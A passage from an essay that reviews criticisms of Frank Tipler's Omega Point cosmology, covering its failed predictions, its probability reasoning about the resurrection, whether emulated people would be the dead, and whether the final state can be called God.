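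Krauss also criticises Tipler's reasoning about probability. Tipler suggests that Jesus rose from the dead when the particles in his body decayed into neutrinos and antineutrinos, which later turned back into atoms. He recognises that such a decay would probably take at least 10^50 times the present age of the universe, so the chance of it happening at the right moment is practically zero. But he also claims that our universe could not exist without the resurrection. Since the universe exists, he concludes that the resurrection is nearly certain.

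Reasoning of this form is sometimes good. Gardner joked in his 1986 review that because he was here, he knew his parents had met. He could be sure of this, however unlikely their meeting was, because we know independently that people need parents.

Compare a man who holds one of a million lottery tickets and tells us, before the draw, that the universe could exist only if his ticket were going to win. Let *p* be the chance that the ticket wins, and *q* our confidence in his claim about the universe. Given that the universe exists, the probability that he wins is

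*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

If we are completely certain of his claim, *q* is 1 and the answer is also 1, however small *p* is. But if we are only 99 per cent certain, the answer is about 1 in 10,000. For him to have an even chance of winning, we would have to put the chance that his claim is wrong at only about one in a million.

Even if we generously set *p* at 10^(−50) for the resurrection, we can give it an even chance only if we allow about 1 chance in 10^50 that Tipler's premise is wrong. Nobody should be that sure of anything in cosmology. The whole conclusion depends on the claim that the universe requires the resurrection, and the only support Krauss found for that claim was a strange "Christian" version of the anthropic principle.

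Krauss called Tipler an honourable man whose desires had got the better of him. Carroll was blunter in a 2009 blog post, *The Varieties of Crackpot Experience*, calling Tipler a crackpot who decides what he wants to be true and then comes up with arguments for it. Tipler may well have reached his conclusions that way, but people sometimes find good arguments for things they want to believe, so critics still need to answer his.

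### Unfalsifiable or refuted?

Critics have called the Omega Point theory both unfalsifiable and refuted. A single claim can't be both, but the theory contains many claims.

Tipler's values for the Higgs mass, the Hubble constant and the density of matter have been refuted, as has his 1994 scenario of a collapse caused by gravity alone. *The Big Questions* counted the Higgs failure in Tipler's favour because science advances by making predictions precise enough to fail. That seems right, so this part of the theory was ordinary science that turned out to be wrong.

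Tipler now admits to Horgan that most of his predictions were wrong. He blames "the worst mistake of my life", which was expecting the universe to accelerate while contracting, when it is accelerating while expanding. Horgan had dismissed the theory as untestable speculation. Tipler answers that it follows from the known laws of physics, so if those laws are correct, the theory is too.

Scientists can legitimately repair a theory after a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 found Neptune. The repair was convincing because it predicted where a new planet could be found.

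Tipler has proposed an observation that could support his theory. In his 2007 paper on quantum gravity, he suggested that the radiation left over from the Big Bang may be a field related to ordinary light that belongs to the weak nuclear force, and that its exchange of energy with the Higgs field would explain dark matter. The billionaire Peter Thiel paid for an apparatus to test whether the radiation differs from ordinary light. Tipler told Horgan that he has seen the expected signal every time, and that "it's looking good for the Omega Point Theory!"

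This does test a claim about the radiation, but it is a poor test of the Omega Point. Tipler says only that the radiation would have this form if the original field survived to the present day. If he had found ordinary light, he could have concluded that the field did not survive and kept the rest of the theory. If he is right about the signal, Oppy's objection applies again, because a universe could contain this radiation and still expand forever.

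The theory's central claim, that the universe will end in a single point after an infinite amount of computation, is unfalsifiable. As Krauss and Turner concluded, no set of observations can settle the fate of the universe, so it could still collapse after another trillion years of expansion. Nor could anyone confirm the claim in advance, since an observer who had watched computers double their speed a thousand times would still have seen only a finite amount of computation.

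In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal calls a speculation scientific if we have strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it, and philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge to answer a philosophical question. By this standard, speculation about the mass of the Higgs boson was scientific, while the Omega Point itself is a philosophical speculation. Philosophical speculation is respectable, and it becomes pseudoscience only when someone presents it as an established result or protects it from every objection.

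The technical appendix of Tipler's book relies on the Omega Point Boundary Condition, an assumption that every possible history of the universe ends in an Omega Point with life surviving to the end. Walker noticed that Tipler uses it to dismiss one difficulty after another. For example, to the objection that quantum fluctuations might destroy all life near the end, Tipler answers that fluctuations of that size "cannot occur because they are prevented by the boundary condition". Walker replied that he could just as well invent a boundary condition that says Jesus will return on Easter Day 2001 and raise the dead.

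## Do God and the resurrection of the dead follow from the physics?

Someone could accept all of Tipler's cosmology and still doubt his claims about God and the resurrection of the dead. In his cosmology, the universe collapses without event horizons, and machines fill it and compute without limit. He also claimed that these machines would bring back the dead and that the final state of the universe would be God.

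### Dr. Tipler meets Dr. Pangloss

Michael Shermer accused Tipler of wishful thinking by titling his 1997 chapter on the theory "Dr. Tipler Meets Dr. Pangloss", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through every disaster that this is the best of all possible worlds. In a preface to the second edition of *Why People Believe Weird Things*, Shermer generalises the accusation, writing that smart people are skilled at defending beliefs "they arrived at for non-smart reasons". He adds that he isn't judging there whether such beliefs are true, so this diagnosis doesn't refute Tipler's argument. He does call proving God by science logically impossible, but his support for this is that most theologians think nobody can do it. They may be right, but a logical impossibility requires a contradiction, and he doesn't identify one.

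Shermer also complained that Tipler trusts that "science will find a way". Redford (2010), in *Reply to Christian Polson-Brown, No. 2*, says this is wrong because Tipler did not yet accept his own theory in 1994. On this reading, the book argues only that *if* certain things are true, the dead will live again. Redford adds that Tipler came to believe in God around 1998, the year astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

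Redford's answer works against the charge that hope had made Tipler a believer by 1994, but not against the charge about future science, because a conditional argument can still ignore difficulties. In 1989, for example, Tipler wrote that future life could simulate the dead from light that left them while they were alive, "ignoring the difficulty of extracting the relevant information from the overall background noise", although that difficulty is most of the problem.

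Tipler's conclusion is also less likely to be true than any one of the six things it requires: a collapse, life throughout the universe, control of the collapse, endless computation, emulations that really are the dead, and a final state that deserves the name "God". If each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, all six together have a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A reader who gives every step an 80 per cent chance should therefore think that the whole theory is probably false. Each step would need a chance of about 89 per cent for the theory to reach even odds.

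This calculation is correct if each 80 per cent is the chance that a step holds *given that the earlier ones do*. If a reader instead judged the six steps separately, the total could be anywhere from zero, if at least one step always fails, to 80 per cent, if they all hold or fail together. Some of Tipler's steps are clearly connected. He thinks steering the collapse takes an infinite amount of computation, so anyone who grants the steering has already granted the computation. That leaves five steps and a total of about 33 per cent.

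If we grant all four steps about physics, the figure rises to 64 per cent. The remaining doubt concerns emulation and God, which astronomical observations cannot resolve.

### Is anybody in the computer?

Oppy argues in *Colonising the Galaxies* that an emulation of a person is only a perfect representation of that person and contains no flesh and blood.

Tipler answers with a thought experiment about a computer model of a city so exact that every atom of every inhabitant has a counterpart in the program. The simulated people can do everything real people do to check that they exist, such as reflecting on their own thoughts. They can't access the hardware from inside the program, so they can't discover that they are simulated, and we can't be sure that we aren't. Tipler then applies the identity of indiscernibles, which he takes to mean that things nobody could ever tell apart are the same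 thing. He concludes that a perfect simulation of the universe is the universe.

Oppy replies that this assumes what Tipler needs to show. Saying that the simulated people can't tell the difference already assumes that they are conscious. A character in a novel may wonder whether he is real without anyone actually wondering. That's a good reply to Tipler, but Oppy offers little argument of his own that a computer couldn't be conscious.

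The disagreement is about whether a simulated mind would think. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated adding machine does add, because adding is just getting from the right inputs to the right sum. Tipler thinks minds are like the adding machine. He says that listening, enjoying, worshipping and loving are human activities, but that at the level of physics they are "information processing and nothing but information processing".

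The philosopher John Searle attacked this view by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an extremely good rulebook. By following the rules, the man writes answers that pass for a native speaker's. He is running the program without understanding a word of Chinese. Tipler objects that a human could no more run such a program by hand than jump to the Moon. As Oppy explains in the longer critique on Internet Infidels, this misses the point. Searle is asking whether running a program *is* understanding, and if we can coherently imagine one without the other, they are different things.

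Tipler has a better reply to a version in which the whole population of China runs the program together. He says that a brain can think even though no single neuron can. Oppy rejects this reply too, but it does show that a system might understand something that none of its parts understands.

Tipler's definition of a person as a program that passes the Turing test is harder to defend. Under this definition, the chatbot that people mistook for a human in Jones and Bergen's experiment would be a person, or at least a chatbot that could pass as human for longer than five minutes would be. An emulated human has a stronger claim to being a person, because it would reproduce what happens inside the brain as well as what the person says.

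### Which you would come back?

Even if Oppy is right about emulations, he sees another way for Tipler to get his resurrection. Machines that could emulate a person could presumably build a physical replica instead. It would still be an open question whether the person who woke up, in the computer or outside it, was the person who died.

In a passage of his chapter that Redford quotes, Shermer asks which memories he would have if he were resurrected. He argues that a Shermer with the memories of only one moment "won't be all of me", and that one with the memories of every moment wouldn't be him either. Redford replies that by this standard nobody survives from one moment to the next, which seems right. A woman of 70 has forgotten most of what she did at 20, but she is still the same woman. Tipler also had a practical answer, which was that the machines could start from someone's memory at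 the instant of death, or twenty minutes or ten years earlier, and put it in a simulated body aged 20.

The freedom to choose a starting point creates a worse problem, though, because the machines could revive you from your memories at 40 and also from your memories at 70. The two would go on to live separate lives, so they can't both be you, and neither has an obviously better claim. Shermer's *What is the Soul, Anyway?* begins with the *Star Trek* episode in which a transporter accident created two William Rikers. Tipler could say that the machines would make only one copy of each person, but then whether you live again would depend on whether they also made somebody else, which is strange.

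Redford thinks a perfect copy must be the original because a complete description of a person is just a very large number. He says that denying the copy is the person is like denying that 3765258724 equals 3765258724. He and Tipler also appeal to quantum mechanics, in which no experiment can distinguish two systems in the same quantum state.

Oppy answers on Internet Infidels that two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. If a perfect quantum replica of Tipler formed by chance and walked out of a Louisiana swamp, Tipler would presumably deny that it had any claim to his family or his money.

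Tipler also argues from the law that if he copied a word-processing program without paying, no court would accept the excuse that his copy was only a replica. Oppy replies that the programmer owns the design, and every copy is an instance of it. But people are responsible for what they do as individuals, so if your exact double committed a murder on Earth while you were on the Moon, you would not be guilty.

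In Tipler's scenario, at least, no replica exists alongside a living original. If someone wakes up with your memories, loves the people you love and carries on with your plans, you might not care much whether philosophers would call that person you. Oppy isn't sure he should take comfort from this, because there might be no connection between his life and the replica's, and the world in which his plans made sense would be gone.

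### Running every possible person

The connection may be missing because the records of the dead may not survive. If they don't, Tipler proposes that the machines emulate every possible human being, which would include everyone who ever lived.

The machines would produce your mother along with countless near-copies who remember a different childhood or different children, and they would have no way to tell which one had lived. A library containing every possible book up to a certain length would have the same problem. It would hold all the lost plays of Sophocles, but also versions with one line changed or a different ending, and no librarian could tell which ones he wrote.

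Mutschler thinks this makes the resurrection meaningless, since "the computer would compute me even if I had never lived", and what actually happened in history would make no difference. In the Christian idea of resurrection, by contrast, God knows what each person did and raises that particular person.

Tipler could answer that a resurrected person has the right memories whether or not the machines know it. That might satisfy the resurrected person, but it is less help to the bereaved. Tipler told them on his first page that the people they had lost would live again, but his fallback provides no way to distinguish those people from strangers who never existed.

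Oppy also doubts that emulating everyone is a finite task. Two people might have identical brains even if one remembers her wedding and the other has only a delusion of one. If what people remember depends partly on what happened to them, then counting possible brains undercounts possible people, and the machines might have to emulate every possible universe. Redford argues that they could. He puts the present state of our universe at no more than 10^123 bits and every possible configuration of it at no more than 2^(10^123) bits, which he says a computer with infinite resources could still handle.

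Oppy also objects that if our universe will one day contain these emulations, a complete emulation of it must contain emulations too, and those must contain more. This regress seems avoidable, because to revive someone who died in 1850, the machines would only need to emulate the universe up to 1850, before it contained any emulations.

### Why would the machines bother?

In his 1989 paper, Tipler admitted that he could not say whether the Omega Point would choose to use its power to raise the dead, but he thought it likely. He argued that life must seek total knowledge to survive, including knowledge of the past. He reasoned that studying a past life closely enough would mean simulating it, and that a good enough simulation would be alive.

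In the book, Tipler also appeals to self-interest. According to Mutschler, he cites economic calculations showing that altruism benefits the altruist, because people who always act selfishly end up worse off. Redford estimates that the whole resurrection would take only an infinitesimal share of the machines' computing power.

Oppy finds it hard to see why the owners of the computers would want to emulate people who once lived. Emulation would use few of their resources, which removes a reason to refuse but doesn't give them a reason to act. A billionaire could leave sugar out for every ant in the garden without noticing the expense, but very few do. Appealing to the benefits of altruism doesn't help much either, because kindness benefits the giver when the recipient can return it or retaliate, and the dead can do neither. Mutschler also objects that kindness for personal gain isn't goodness.

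Curiosity is a better motive, and it would give the machines a reason to reconstruct people from their old light if that light is readable. But it doesn't fit Tipler's fallback, which is to run every possible person if the light can't be read. That would teach the machines nothing about who really lived, so they would need to care about the dead for the dead's own sake.

Curiosity also gives the machines no reason to be kind. The most informative simulation of the past would be an exact one, including every plague and torture chamber. If emulations are people, they would suffer all of it again. Tipler recognized that a resurrected life could merely repeat the original. He believed that the machines could offer something much better, a life of continued growth and exploration, but he wrote that if the dead get heaven rather than hell, they will owe it to the Omega Point's "grace". Calculating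 how much computing power will exist would not show whether those who control it will be merciful.

### Can a point be God?

Tipler argues that the final state can be called God because it is everywhere, controls everything and holds infinite information. Oppy replies that in Jewish and Christian theology, "God" means a personal creator and sustainer of the universe. A boundary point of spacetime can't be a person, or create or sustain anything.

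Oppy treats this as a question about when an old word fits a new theory. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they kept the word "water" because H₂O does almost everything people thought water did. Chemists had also believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were said to give off, but they found nothing that behaved enough like it and concluded that it did not exist. Oppy thinks Tipler should conclude the same about God, and that Tipler would still be an atheist even if every claim about the Omega Point were true.

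Tipler dismisses this kind of objection as a quibble and quotes David Hume's complaint that philosophers mistake disputes about words for important controversies. But the word "God" matters because people who hear that physicists have found God will expect someone who made the world and may be listening to them.

It isn't clear that the Omega Point is omniscient. Something can be true at every stage on the way to a limit and false at the limit itself. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on are all less than 1, but their limit is 1. Oppy makes the same objection to Tipler. At every moment before the end, the machines have stored only a finite amount of information, and the Omega Point is not a later moment at which they have stored the rest.

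Tipler says that God has two aspects, one that grows within time and one that is complete outside it. The machines within time might well be people, but they would always have more to learn, and the point outside time contains no people. Tipler counts the Omega Point as a person because the machines could always run programs that pass the Turing test. But running such programs does not make the Omega Point a person, just as containing millions of people who could pass the test does not make France a person.

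Birtel (1995), in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, thinks that critics misunderstand the mathematics. Adding a single point to an infinite flat plane closes it up into a sphere, with the new point as its north pole. Every path that heads off to infinity now arrives at the pole. The pole was never in the plane, but it has a definite relation to all those paths, much as Tipler's point does to every history. This helpful picture shows that there is nothing mystical about a point outside spacetime, but it doesn't show that the point has a mind.

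In 1989, Tipler based his claim about creation on an early version of the boundary condition that Walker mocked. He argued that if every history has to end in an Omega Point, the end of time determines the laws of physics and everything that exists, and in that sense "creates the physical universe". He could not prove that the condition is mathematically possible to meet. Even if it is, it could determine what exists without creating it.

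Tipler also argues that the universe has to exist. By his definition, a universe physically exists if it contains beings who think and feel that they exist, and it must go on existing for as long as life in it can continue. Mutschler objects that physics rests on experiment, so it can't show that anything exists necessarily. Oppy notes on Internet Infidels that our universe had no living observers for most of its past. If it could exist before life began, it is hard to see why it couldn't exist after life ends.

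### The theologians disagree

Pannenberg, a German Protestant theologian whose work Tipler drew on, welcomed the book. He thought theologians should be ashamed that a self-described atheist saw more room for the resurrection in modern science than many of them did. But he found it unclear how the machines could bring back carbon-based creatures in a universe too hot for their bodies. He admitted that Christians have a similar problem, since they expect the dead to return as the same people and yet completely transformed. He also wrote that Christian hope does not depend on Tipler's physics.

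Birtel, Tipler's colleague at Tulane, goes further and calls the book the best attempt yet to integrate science and religion. He argues that any consistent model of life after death, however outrageous, counts against dismissing the idea out of hand. That is true, but Oppy denies that Tipler's model is consistent, and a consistent model can still be very unlikely. Birtel also thinks that Tipler stretches the model to explain too much, writes arrogantly and mostly neglects ethics.

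Mutschler, who taught theology and philosophy in Frankfurt, calls the theory a scientistic myth that is illogical, grim and meaningless. He challenges Tipler to derive the watch on his wrist from the laws of physics before trying to derive the resurrection. The challenge is a little unfair as a criticism of the 1994 book, since physics can permit watches without predicting them, but it is a better objection to Tipler's later claim that the laws require life to steer the collapse. Mutschler asks what would happen if humanity decided not to colonise the universe.

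He finds the theory grim because it would require enormous spending on space travel and particle accelerators but doesn't address pollution, weapons or overpopulation. By his figures the Sun will last another 7 billion years, so he suggests we could spend the next 7,000 years on more important matters first. He is puzzled that Pannenberg was so kind to a book that never discusses Pannenberg's own objections to reducing everything to physics.

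John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, was less hostile. In a *New Scientist* review that Oppy quotes, he writes that Tipler's references to theologians "often seem to trade upon verbal parallels", but he also finds "an interesting degree of parallelism". A resemblance between two ideas is not evidence that either is true, but some of Tipler's parallels are better than others. His comparison of the mind as a program with Thomas Aquinas's idea of the soul has some merit, because Aquinas thought that a human soul needs a body in order to think, much as a program needs a computer.

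These claims rest on Tipler's conviction that theology is either nonsense or a future branch of physics. The universe is everything that exists, he argues, so if God exists, God is part of the universe and physicists will eventually find Him. Oppy points out on Internet Infidels that "universe" can mean either everything that exists or everything connected to us in space and time, which is what physicists study. Most believers think God exists outside space and time, so Tipler's definition can't prove them wrong. Pannenberg told his fellow theologians that they had no reason to worry about losing their field to physics.
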